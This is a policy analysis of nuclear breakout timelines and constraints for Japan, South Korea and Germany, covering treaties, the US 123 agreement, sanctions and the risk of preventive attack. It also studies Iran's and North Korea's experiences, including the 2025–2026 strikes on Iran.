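Other governments never settled whether the argument was valid. On 12 February 2003 the IAEA's board declared North Korea in further breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council. But the NPT's members had issued no joint statement on the withdrawal itself, according to a legal note, *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011). The notice period had no visible effect on North Korea's timetable, and the Council imposed sanctions over the nuclear programme only after the country's first test in October 2006, almost four years after it announced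 its withdrawal.

North Korea had little foreign trade to lose, so its experience is a better guide to the law than to what would happen to Japan. A state leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty remains bound by it until its three-month notice runs out. Three months is a small part of an estimate of three to five years, but it is half of the six months often quoted for Japan. In 2009 the Security Council affirmed that a state stays responsible for breaches it committed before leaving.

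Withdrawal would therefore add little time and would not by itself stop an attempt. The main damage would be political. Bunde and colleagues think that a European withdrawal could quite possibly end the global nuclear order, because European governments have led the effort to hold other states to the treaty and other states might withdraw too.

### Germany's other treaties

Germany has promised more than the NPT requires. West Germany renounced the production of atomic weapons in a 1954 protocol, though Rombach says Chancellor Konrad Adenauer regarded this commitment as temporary. The two German states signed the Two Plus Four Treaty with the United States, the Soviet Union, France and the United Kingdom in 1990. In it, they reaffirmed that they would not make, possess or control nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and bound the united Germany to the same promise.

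The Two Plus Four Treaty has no withdrawal clause, so Germany could not leave by giving notice. It would need the consent of the other parties, including Russia, or have to breach the treaty. Chancellor Friedrich Merz named this treaty and the NPT in a television interview in July 2025 and said, "I see no chance at all of changing these treaties."

Rombach thinks that breaking the treaty might also give Russia a pretext for action against eastern Germany. He describes a Russian disinformation campaign claiming that Germany's sovereignty depends on its renunciation of nuclear weapons, and that the four wartime Allies could take that sovereignty back. This is false, because the Allies gave up their remaining rights in 1990.

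Inspectors from Euratom, the European atomic energy community that dates from 1957, check that member states do not divert civil nuclear material to other uses. Euratom is also the formal legal owner of the fissile material under its safeguards, so a German government could not simply reassign civil material to a weapons programme. Membership does not rule out such a programme, since France has one.

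The delay these treaties cause would probably depend on how serious the emergency was. A government that thought the country's survival was at stake might ignore them. Bunde and colleagues accept that a government could do so if Russia threatened it with nuclear weapons and no ally supported it. In any lesser emergency, the treaties give opponents in parliament and the courts strong grounds for stopping a programme.

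### South Korea's agreement with the United States

South Korea's most important legal limit is its "123 agreement" with the United States, which Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act requires before the United States can share significant civil nuclear technology. The present agreement took effect on 25 November 2015 for twenty years (Orta, 2026, *Rethinking the U.S.-South Korea 123 Agreement in a New Strategic Era*). South Korea needs American consent to enrich or reprocess material that it obtains under the agreement. Seoul asked for this consent in advance during the negotiations but did not get it (Ellen Kim, 2026, *The U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is a Test Case*). In a 1992 declaration with North Korea, South Korea also promised not to have enrichment or reprocessing plants, though the North broke its side long ago.

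After a summit on 29 October 2025, the White House said in a fact sheet that it "supports the process that will lead to" civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, consistent with the 123 agreement and American law (quoted in International Panel on Fissile Materials, *United States pledges support for enrichment, reprocessing, and naval reactors*, 2025). Arms Control Association's *U.S. Supports South Korean Enrichment, Reprocessing* calls this a reversal of the long-standing bipartisan policy of refusing such requests because the same plants could make material for weapons. The article predicts that Washington will press for limits.

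The United States and South Korea held their first round of talks in Seoul on 2 and 3 June 2026, according to Reuters' *US, South Korea discuss nuclear cooperation in security talks* (2026). The Standard's version of the Reuters story adds that the discussion of enrichment and reprocessing was tied to revising the existing agreement, and that Seoul described it as purely civilian and commercial. ROK-US Policy Brief's *Operationalizing U.S.–ROK Nuclear Cooperation* (2026), from Seoul National University, says that both sides promised milestones and a review of progress within the year, and that South Korea may want to rewrite the agreement soon. By July, the South Korean news site Newspim reported that the working-level talks were in difficulty and moving far more slowly than expected.

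American officials still support South Korea's nuclear industry. Park Ji-won (2026), in *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'*, reports that an American official said on 29 October that the 123 agreement does not keep Korean companies out of reactor projects in the United States or elsewhere. The official also said that the United States had put about $3 billion into its own enrichment capacity to supply reactors at home and abroad. If the United States hopes to sell fuel, it may be less eager to help customers make their own.

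Ellen Kim suggests watching Saudi Arabia. Its civil nuclear agreement with the United States, signed on 22 July 2026, left open enrichment on Saudi soil, depending on a two-year feasibility study. The next day President Trump said the deal would take effect only if Saudi Arabia normalised relations with Israel. South Korea could face similar conditions unrelated to nuclear energy.

Neither the present agreement nor a revised one would permit weapons work. A revision matters for breakout time because new plants could provide the fissile material that South Korea lacks. For the same reason, calls for a national bomb are a problem for South Korean negotiators. Lee reports that Eliot Kang, the former American official, told reporters in June that such calls make "things complicated".

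### Why analysts expect early discovery

Bunde and colleagues write that other countries would almost certainly detect a German weapons programme early, and Rombach thinks a free and open society would find it "tremendously difficult" to conceal one. Neither goes into much detail, but several things would make a programme hard to hide. The IAEA keeps accounts of civil nuclear material in Germany, Japan and South Korea, and its inspectors visit the plants. Parliaments vote on budgets, and newspapers and courts can question the spending. American forces work alongside all three militaries. In Germany, the chancellor would usually need the agreement of a coalition partner, and the British and Dutch governments share ownership of the company that runs the enrichment plant.

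France kept its 1954 decision secret, but it had neither international inspectors at its plants nor a treaty promise to break. Later cases support the expectation that a secret programme would be discovered early, although no democracy has tested this with a full programme. The United States found out about South Korea's weapons project in the 1970s. South Korean scientists later carried out small experiments outside safeguards, which became public in 2004. Dalton (2019) writes in *Policy Implications of Nuclear Hedging* that these revelations made people suspect that South Korea had never entirely lost interest in weapons. The IAEA's board expressed serious concern but did not refer South Korea to the Security Council, so discovery need not bring a harsh response if the activity is small and the country cooperates.

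Formal reactions can be quick by diplomatic standards. The IAEA demanded a special inspection in North Korea in February 1993, its board found a breach on 1 April, and the Security Council called on the country to comply on 11 May. Discovery would give other governments time to slow or stop the work, though it would not slow the work by itself. The longer the state actually needed to build a weapon, the more time they would have.

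### Sanctions, fuel and the alliance

The Security Council could order sanctions, but the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom can each veto them. China would probably want to punish Japan, and Russia to punish Germany, but the United States could block either attempt. The heaviest penalties would then come from individual governments. American law requires sanctions on most countries that explode a nuclear device, and the United States imposed them on India and Pakistan after their 1998 tests. It had lifted most of them by the end of 2001, and neither country gave up its weapons. Germany, Japan and South Korea depend far more on exports than India and Pakistan did at the time, so sanctions would hurt them more, though their trading partners would also lose more by imposing them. Rombach thinks that even hedging would expose Germany to sanctions.

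A state that ended safeguards would lose most of its lawful fuel suppliers, because Article III of the NPT forbids members to supply nuclear material, or equipment for processing it, to states without nuclear weapons unless the material is under safeguards. American law also requires 123 agreements to let the United States demand the return of what it has supplied if the partner explodes a device or ends IAEA safeguards. Of South Korea, Japan and Germany, South Korea would be the most exposed to a cut-off because it relies heavily on its reactors and has no enrichment plants. Japan also imports its uranium. Germany has no power reactors left to supply, so it would lose export business but no electricity.

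The loss of fuel would put pressure on a government but would not directly slow its weapons work. The loss could also be temporary. Supplier countries restricted nuclear trade with India after its 1974 test but granted it an exemption in 2008.

Of the possible penalties, the threat of losing American protection has the best record of stopping allies from building nuclear weapons. It worked on South Korea and Taiwan, although Dalton also gives some credit to South Korea's change of regime. Rombach adds that a German programme would damage NATO's unity and the credibility of its nuclear deterrence. Unless a government believed the American guarantee was already worthless, it would be giving up existing protection for a deterrent that would take years to build.

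### The window of vulnerability

Daniel Sneider's "window of vulnerability" is the period when a neighbour that feared the finished weapon would have the strongest reason to act, because the state building it could not yet use it to deter anyone. The Israeli and American attacks on Iran's nuclear sites have made the danger of such a response easier to imagine.

In Sneider's article for the Korea Economic Institute, Ankit Panda expects China and Russia to begin with measures short of war, such as cyberattacks. He thinks they might not go further if the United States kept up even a limited umbrella. Siegfried Hecker suggests North Korea might bring in Russia. Rombach has no doubt that Moscow would be determined to stop a German programme before it could threaten Russia. Bunde and colleagues mention possible preventive attacks on German facilities, and think a Polish programme would be even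 more exposed because Poland lacks nuclear material and the plants to make it.

None of these writers estimates how likely an attack is, and the historical precedents are mixed. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither country had a nuclear-armed ally committed to its defence. American officials considered attacking China's programme in the early 1960s and decided against it. Japan and Germany each host tens of thousands of American troops today, so a rival that attacked either country while its alliance with the United States lasted would risk war with the United States.

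A Japanese or German government would probably seek a bomb only after losing faith in the alliance, and a rival might have stopped believing in it too. The country would then begin the work when it had the least protection, and a longer programme would leave it exposed to attack for longer. An attack might only delay the work, and some attacks have strengthened a government's resolve, as Hymans argues Israel's attack on Iraq did. But a government that expected to be attacked might decide not to start a weapons programme.

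### If Washington did not object

Some analysts think most of these penalties depend on the United States and could largely disappear. Sneider says two things have held back Japan and South Korea, a credible American nuclear umbrella and active American opposition to allied bombs, and that both are now in question. Trump has at times hinted that he might not object. Hecker argues that the consequences would be much less severe if the United States did not punish a state for building a bomb. Without American pressure, the threat that stopped South Korea in the 1970s would be gone, and Washington could block sanctions at the United Nations.

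A country that doubts the American nuclear umbrella would also have less reason to fear losing it by building a weapon. Richard Samuels, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sneider that the American promise was "never completely credible to the Japanese". Noboru Yamaguchi, a retired Japanese general who advises the government, said, "Now I don't believe in any kind of deterrence."

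Bunde and colleagues describe a European version, in which a United States committed to leaving Europe entirely might tolerate or even assist a limited German or Polish programme. Other European governments might then accept the programme as better than having no additional deterrent. They consider this scenario unlikely "though no longer unthinkable". Some Americans already favour a German bomb, arguing that it would make it easier for the United States to leave.

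The argument is strongest for South Korea, whose main legal limit is an agreement with Washington and whose public mostly supports a bomb. But the 2026 talks suggest that a president's goodwill may not be enough. More than a year after Trump and President Lee Jae Myung agreed on civil enrichment, a much smaller step than building a bomb, South Korea still has no revised agreement, and Congress would review any new one.

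American tolerance of allied bombs would do less for Germany and Japan. Germany would still need a two-thirds majority in parliament, if Rombach is right, and would still be bound by a treaty to which Russia is a party. Nor would American tolerance reassure China. Samuels similarly says that adversaries are the ones who have to be convinced. If the United States tolerated allied bombs because it was leaving, it would also be removing the troops whose presence makes an attack on its allies so risky.

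American policy could also change before the work was finished. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and a three-to-five-year Japanese or German programme started now would still be under way when his successor took office.

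## Iran as a test of the estimates

The United States stopped South Korea and Taiwan from building nuclear weapons by threatening to withdraw its protection. That threat could never work on the Islamic Republic of Iran, which has no nuclear-armed ally. Iran is also much poorer than Japan, South Korea or Germany, and has been under sanctions for decades. Other governments have long suspected it of wanting a bomb, and its two main enemies, the United States and Israel, have nuclear weapons.

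Iran is still worth studying because officials have published breakout estimates for it more often than for any other state. These estimates go back more than a decade and shaped first a diplomatic agreement and then the arguments for war.

Few analysts doubt that Iran wanted the option of a bomb. Zimmt (2026), in *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons*, a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, dates the revival of Iran's nuclear work to the mid-1980s, during the war with Iraq. Former president Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani said in 2015 that the leadership had wanted to be able to turn to nuclear weapons in an emergency, but insisted that it never planned to. American intelligence agencies believe Iran ran a weapons programme until late 2003. Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader until his death in 2026, called nuclear weapons religiously forbidden, but according to Zimmt he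 never stopped believing that being close to having them would protect the regime.

### Days for the material, months for the weapon

The best-known figure comes from the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers. For at least ten years, the deal's limits would have kept Iran at least a year away from having enough fissile material for one weapon. Before the deal, Iran would have needed two to three months, according to an earlier Congressional Research Service report.

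The choice of a year was political. Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on President Obama's National Security Council, later wrote that a year would give other governments enough time to organise a response. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service that the figure had also helped in "selling it politically". Critics then complained that the deal provided only 12 months.

The one-year estimate covered only the production of fissile material, as the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* notes. In 2015 the distinction made little practical difference, because American intelligence thought weaponisation would also take about a year and assumed Iran could do both at once. People who said Iran was a year from a bomb were therefore about right, though partly because the two estimates happened to match.

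The two timelines diverged after President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and Iran began to exceed the deal's limits the following year. By 2021, CSIS's *Iran’s Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy* reported a breakout time of a couple of months and expressed doubt that anyone could restore the full year, because Iran would keep the knowledge it had gained. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, then the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, told a congressional hearing that Iran would have needed about 12 months to produce one bomb's worth of material in 2018 and now needed "about 12 days". Estimates of the time needed to build a weapon fell much less, if at all.

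The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero* gives estimates ranging from zero to about two years. Zero is the time Iran would need to produce enough nuclear material for a weapon. The institute thought a crude weapon or an underground test would take up to six months, and weapons on ballistic missiles a year or two.

| Date | Who gave the estimate | Goal | Time |
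|---|---|---|---|
| Before the 2015 deal | American officials | Material for one weapon | Two to three months |
| Before the 2015 deal | American officials | A weapon | Up to a year |
| 2015 | Goal of the nuclear deal | Material for one weapon | At least a year |
| 2015 | American intelligence | Weaponisation | About a year |
| 2021 | CSIS | Material for one weapon | A couple of months |
| March 2022 | State Department official | Material for one weapon | As little as a week |
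| April 2022 | State Department official | Weaponisation | About a year |
| 2022 | Institute for Science and International Security | A crude weapon or a test | Within six months |
| 2022 | Institute for Science and International Security | Weapons on ballistic missiles | A year or two |
| February 2023 | Colin Kahl | Material for one weapon | About 12 days |
| March 2023 | General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | "An actual nuclear weapon" | Several months |
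| July 2024 | Antony Blinken, secretary of state | Material for one weapon | One or two weeks |
| May 2025 | Defense Intelligence Agency | Material for one weapon | Probably less than a week |
| June 2025 | Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister | A weapon | A few months to a year |

Headlines often confused the time needed to produce fissile material with the time needed to build a weapon. Blinken's July 2024 estimate was for fissile material, but CNN's headline said that Iran's "nuclear weapon breakout time" was probably down to one or two weeks. Someone who read only the headline could have thought Iran was that close to having a bomb.

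Specialists make this mistake too. Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence analyst now at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, cites that headline in *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) to support a sentence about how soon Iran could produce a bomb. In an interview for Texas National Security Review's *Iran's Nuclear Tightrope Between Power and Peril* (2026), he says the 2015 deal tried to keep Iran a year from breaking out "to a nuclear weapon". He clearly knows the difference, since elsewhere in the article he gives separate timelines for the material and the weapon work. The everyday use of "breakout" makes it very easy to confuse them.

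The longer estimates are not much firmer than the headlines. Milley did not explain his assumptions. The State Department's one-year estimate was for the fastest path that analysts thought reasonable, given what they believed Iran did not know. The estimates for material also had a weakness, because they assumed that Iran would use plants it had declared to inspectors. American officials long thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones, although neither they nor the IAEA have publicly described evidence that it did.

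These estimates remain untested because each one starts from an Iranian decision to build a weapon. American intelligence said in 2025 that Khamenei had not reauthorised the programme he suspended in 2003. By these estimates, Iran spent more than three years within about two weeks of having the material for a weapon, but never produced it. The estimates could all have been right about Iran's capability without helping to predict whether it would build a weapon.

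### From the threshold to the war of 2026

Iran did give analysts a test of whether being close to a bomb protects a country. Brewer describes how Iran tried to use this position after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023 and a regional war began. For about six months the approach seemed to work. The United States declined to censure Iran at the IAEA's board in November 2023 and March 2024, partly because it feared that Iran would respond by expanding its nuclear work.

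In April 2024, after Iran and Israel had begun to attack each other directly, the Iranian general responsible for guarding the nuclear sites warned that an Israeli attack on them could make Iran rethink its nuclear doctrine. The next day Israel destroyed air defences near one of the sites. Dolzikova and Savill (2024) warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that Iran's near-threshold status had not deterred Israel and that the programme was a tempting target.

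Over the following months Israel crippled Hezbollah, Iran's strongest partner, and destroyed Iran's best air defences. Iranian officials then made far fewer nuclear threats, although the danger of an attack had grown. Brewer infers that they had come to see the threats as inviting an attack. Meanwhile Iranian scientists were quietly doing research that would shorten the time needed to build a weapon, and in July 2024 American intelligence dropped its standard statement that Iran was not undertaking the key weapons work. American officials still saw no sign that Iran had decided to build a weapon.

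Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, hitting nuclear sites, scientists and senior commanders, and the United States then bombed the main enrichment sites. Defending the operation, Netanyahu said of an Iranian bomb, "It could be a year. It could be within a few months". His estimate was many times longer than the Defense Intelligence Agency's estimate, published a month earlier, of the time Iran would need to produce the material for a bomb alone.

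The war of June 2025 lasted 12 days. Iran then rebuilt its missile stocks, and mass protests broke out early in 2026. On 28 February the United States and Israel launched a much larger attack, which Brewer says aimed to topple the government. The attack killed Khamenei, and his son Mojtaba succeeded him. Iran struck American bases and energy sites in the Gulf and used its control of the Strait of Hormuz, the main route for Gulf oil, to pressure the world economy.

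The two sides signed a preliminary deal in June, according to Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026), but the war continued. In September, Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) described the fighting as entering its seventh month. Bahrain was still reporting Iranian attacks in mid-November. On 20 November, CBS News' *U.S. and Israel considering new assault on Iran, sources say* reported that Israel wanted another joint operation but that it was unclear whether Trump was willing.

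### Capability and intent since the strikes

Nobody outside Iran can now estimate its breakout time as confidently as in 2022 to 2025. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors in June 2025, and they have not seen the bombed sites since. Rafael Grossi told the agency's board in September 2026 that it had been unable to verify the programme for more than a year, which he called a "serious proliferation concern" (The Jerusalem Post's *Watchdog unable to verify Iran’s nuclear program for over a year*). The Congressional Research Service wrote in April that it was unclear how both campaigns had affected Iran's ability to build a weapon, and that it knew of no current public timeline for weaponisation.

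According to most assessments, the strikes seriously damaged the programme but did not end it. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) quotes Ellie Geranmayeh of the European Council on Foreign Relations, who told the *New York Times* in August that "the capability is largely still there". Zimmt also lists surviving material, equipment and expertise.

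Analysts disagree about whether Iran is rebuilding. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, testified in March that it had not resumed enrichment. Zimmt says that in the months after the June 2025 strikes Iran worked to restore some capability at two sites, one of them a new underground complex called Pickaxe Mountain. But in late October Grossi said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair the damaged plants (Sky News Arabia's *غروسي: لا مؤشرات على إعادة إيران بناء منشآتها النووية المتضررة* (2026)). In early November, according to Sputnik, he added that inspectors had found no nuclear activity at Pickaxe Mountain when they last visited, and that Iran had no nuclear weapon. These statements are partly compatible, because one site is new and the other damaged, and because Grossi can report only what inspectors saw or satellites can show.

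By 18 November, according to Asharq Al-Awsat, Grossi was saying that the agency did not know where Iran's nuclear material was and that Tehran had tied the inspectors' return to a wider agreement. In December Mohammad Eslami, Iran's nuclear chief, confirmed that the country had no IAEA inspectors and said the new supreme leader had not authorised talks. He also said Iran had the expertise to rebuild the damaged installations (Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026)). Press TV belongs to the Iranian state, which has reason to sound defiant and to exaggerate what it can repair.

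Intent is even harder to judge. American intelligence based its view largely on the decisions of Khamenei, who is now dead. The Yeshiva World's *Threat Of Iran Pursuing Nuclear Weapons Higher Now Than Before War* reported in June that Western officials saw a greater risk of a secret Iranian weapon than before the first strikes. This account is second-hand and from a small news site, but it fits the public debate in Tehran. Ali Shamkhani, a former defence minister and adviser to Khamenei, said on television in October 2025 that if he could go back to the 1990s he would support building a bomb. A month earlier, 71 members of parliament had called for one.

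Zimmt thinks the argument in Tehran remains unsettled. Some Iranian writers doubt that a bomb would have helped, pointing out that Israel's nuclear weapons did not stop Iran from firing missiles at it in 2024. Since the war began, many in Tehran have also come to see control of the Strait of Hormuz as more valuable than the nuclear option. Zimmt warns that some of the doubters may be officials trying to hide a secret programme, though he thinks others are sincere.

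### Too close, or not close enough

Foreign analysts have drawn two lessons from the failure of Iran's halfway position. The first, argued by Ankit Panda in remarks quoted by the Korea Economic Institute, is that Iran chose the worst possible posture. It was near enough to a weapon to justify a preventive attack, "yet unwilling to cross the threshold that might have actually prevented one". Grajewski and Panda (2026), in *The Stunning Failure of Iranian Deterrence*, add that by advertising its progress to gain leverage over Washington, Iran showed its enemies what they would need to destroy.

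Supporters of nuclear latency had expected it to offer more protection. Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach found that states with latency were less likely to become targets in disputes. Fuhrmann thinks latency can deter if a state can make fissile material, has a lot at stake and is not unmistakably building a bomb. Brewer judges that Iran met all three conditions, the last with some qualification. Two months before the June 2025 attack, Fuhrmann suggested in War on the Rocks that Iran had come close enough to a weapon for its enemies to wonder whether it already had one, and that this doubt might restrain them. Israel attacked anyway, apparently confident in its intelligence that Iran had no weapon.

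Brewer's history also shows that latency gave Israel a reason to attack Iran but does not by itself explain the attack. Iran had been at the threshold for some time before anyone attacked its nuclear sites. Israel considered hitting them in October 2024 but held back, mainly, Brewer thinks, because the Biden administration urged restraint. By June 2025 Israel had its opportunity, because Iran had lost its best defences and a different American president was willing to let the attack go ahead.

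The other lesson is that Iran should have built a weapon. *The Iranian Bomb That Wasn’t* (2025), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, argues that Iran failed because it did not try hard enough, and predicts that many other countries will draw the same conclusion. It contrasts Iran with Pakistan, whose weapons have kept Indian retaliation limited. Grajewski and Panda do not recommend this course, but they expect a surviving Iranian leadership to conclude that staying at the threshold is more dangerous than crossing it. They also think wars fought to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons can speed it up by making the bomb look more valuable.

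This reading leaves out the hardest part, which is how Iran would have finished a bomb before it was attacked. Zimmt thinks Khamenei held back because he feared that an order to build one would start a war with Israel or, worse, the United States. Brewer believes that American and Israeli intelligence was good enough to make Iran's leaders doubt that they could finish in time. An order in 2023 might only have brought the attack sooner. Shamkhani's regret is about the 1990s, when Iran had far less to work with and would have needed much longer.

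### Why North Korea got there

North Korea did build a bomb, and its example is the main support for the second lesson. In *Why North Korea Got the Bomb (And Iran Did Not, for Now)*, an article for the Stimson Center's website 38 North, Park and Kidron (2026) attribute the difference to the two countries' neighbours. Israel was willing to use force against Iraq, Syria and Iran and to accept the consequences of a war, while South Korea was not willing to do so against the North.

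Park and Kidron's main evidence is the crisis of June 1994, when the United States was planning a strike on North Korea's main nuclear site. South Korean President Kim Young-sam summoned the American ambassador and then appealed to President Clinton. He said that war would kill countless people and wreck the economy, and that allowing it would be a sin "before history and the Korean people". By his own account, he talked Clinton out of the strike. Fourteen years later, according to a leaked American cable, he privately told a diplomat that he regretted doing so. Park and Kidron say that his next two successors did not consider force an option either.

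A politician's memoir is likely to exaggerate his influence over an American president. South Korea also had less freedom to act than Israel, because North Korean artillery could reach Seoul, while Iran could not threaten Israel in a comparable way until its missiles improved. Israel's record is less clear than the comparison suggests. If Hymans is right, the 1981 attack on Iraq's reactor made Saddam more determined, and Park and Kidron write in their title that Iran has been stopped only "for now".

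Grajewski and Panda instead attribute North Korea's success to how quickly and secretly it moved after 2002, before other countries could organise a response. Both explanations may be partly true. North Korea took 29 years by Hymans's dates, so it was not quick overall, and it could take that long only because nobody attacked it. For a breakout estimate, this means the number of months matters less than what the neighbours are prepared to do during them.

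### What carries over to Japan, South Korea and Germany

The confusion over goals applies equally to Japan, since people quote its six-month estimate as loosely as headlines quoted the material estimates for Iran. Iran also shows that a state can remain very close to a stated goal for years without moving to reach it, as Japan has for decades by most accounts.

Panda's warning applies less well to Japan and Germany. Daniel Sneider argues that Japan and South Korea may also be close enough to a bomb to alarm their adversaries but not close enough to deter them. Yet China has complained about Japan's plutonium for many years without attacking, because Japan hosts American troops and has accepted inspection of its whole nuclear sector. Iran, by contrast, was fighting Israel through armed groups across the region while its officials publicly threatened to build a bomb. Germany has the same protection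 as Japan, and its government is not asking for a bomb.

Latency can also give an ally leverage over Washington. Sneider reports that Japan's capability works partly this way, quietly signaling that Tokyo might build its own weapons if U.S. guarantees weakened. The failure of Iran's deterrent is weak evidence about whether that signal works. Several specialists whom Brewer cites think South Korea has struggled to use its latency this way.

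These advantages belong to countries that have not decided to build a weapon and still have their alliances. If Japan or Germany lost American protection and ordered a bomb, Panda's description would fit much better, and its civil plants would be at least as well known to its enemies as Iran's were. Israel's restraint in 2024 depended heavily on the United States. China and Russia would not need anyone's consent to attack, although attacking a large industrial country with strong conventional forces would do them far more harm than Israel suffered in June 2025.

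South Korea is the most exposed of the three in one respect, because it would first have to build plants to produce fissile material within sight of a nuclear-armed neighbour. That neighbour would then be deciding whether to go to war over a rival's programme, as Seoul was in 1994.
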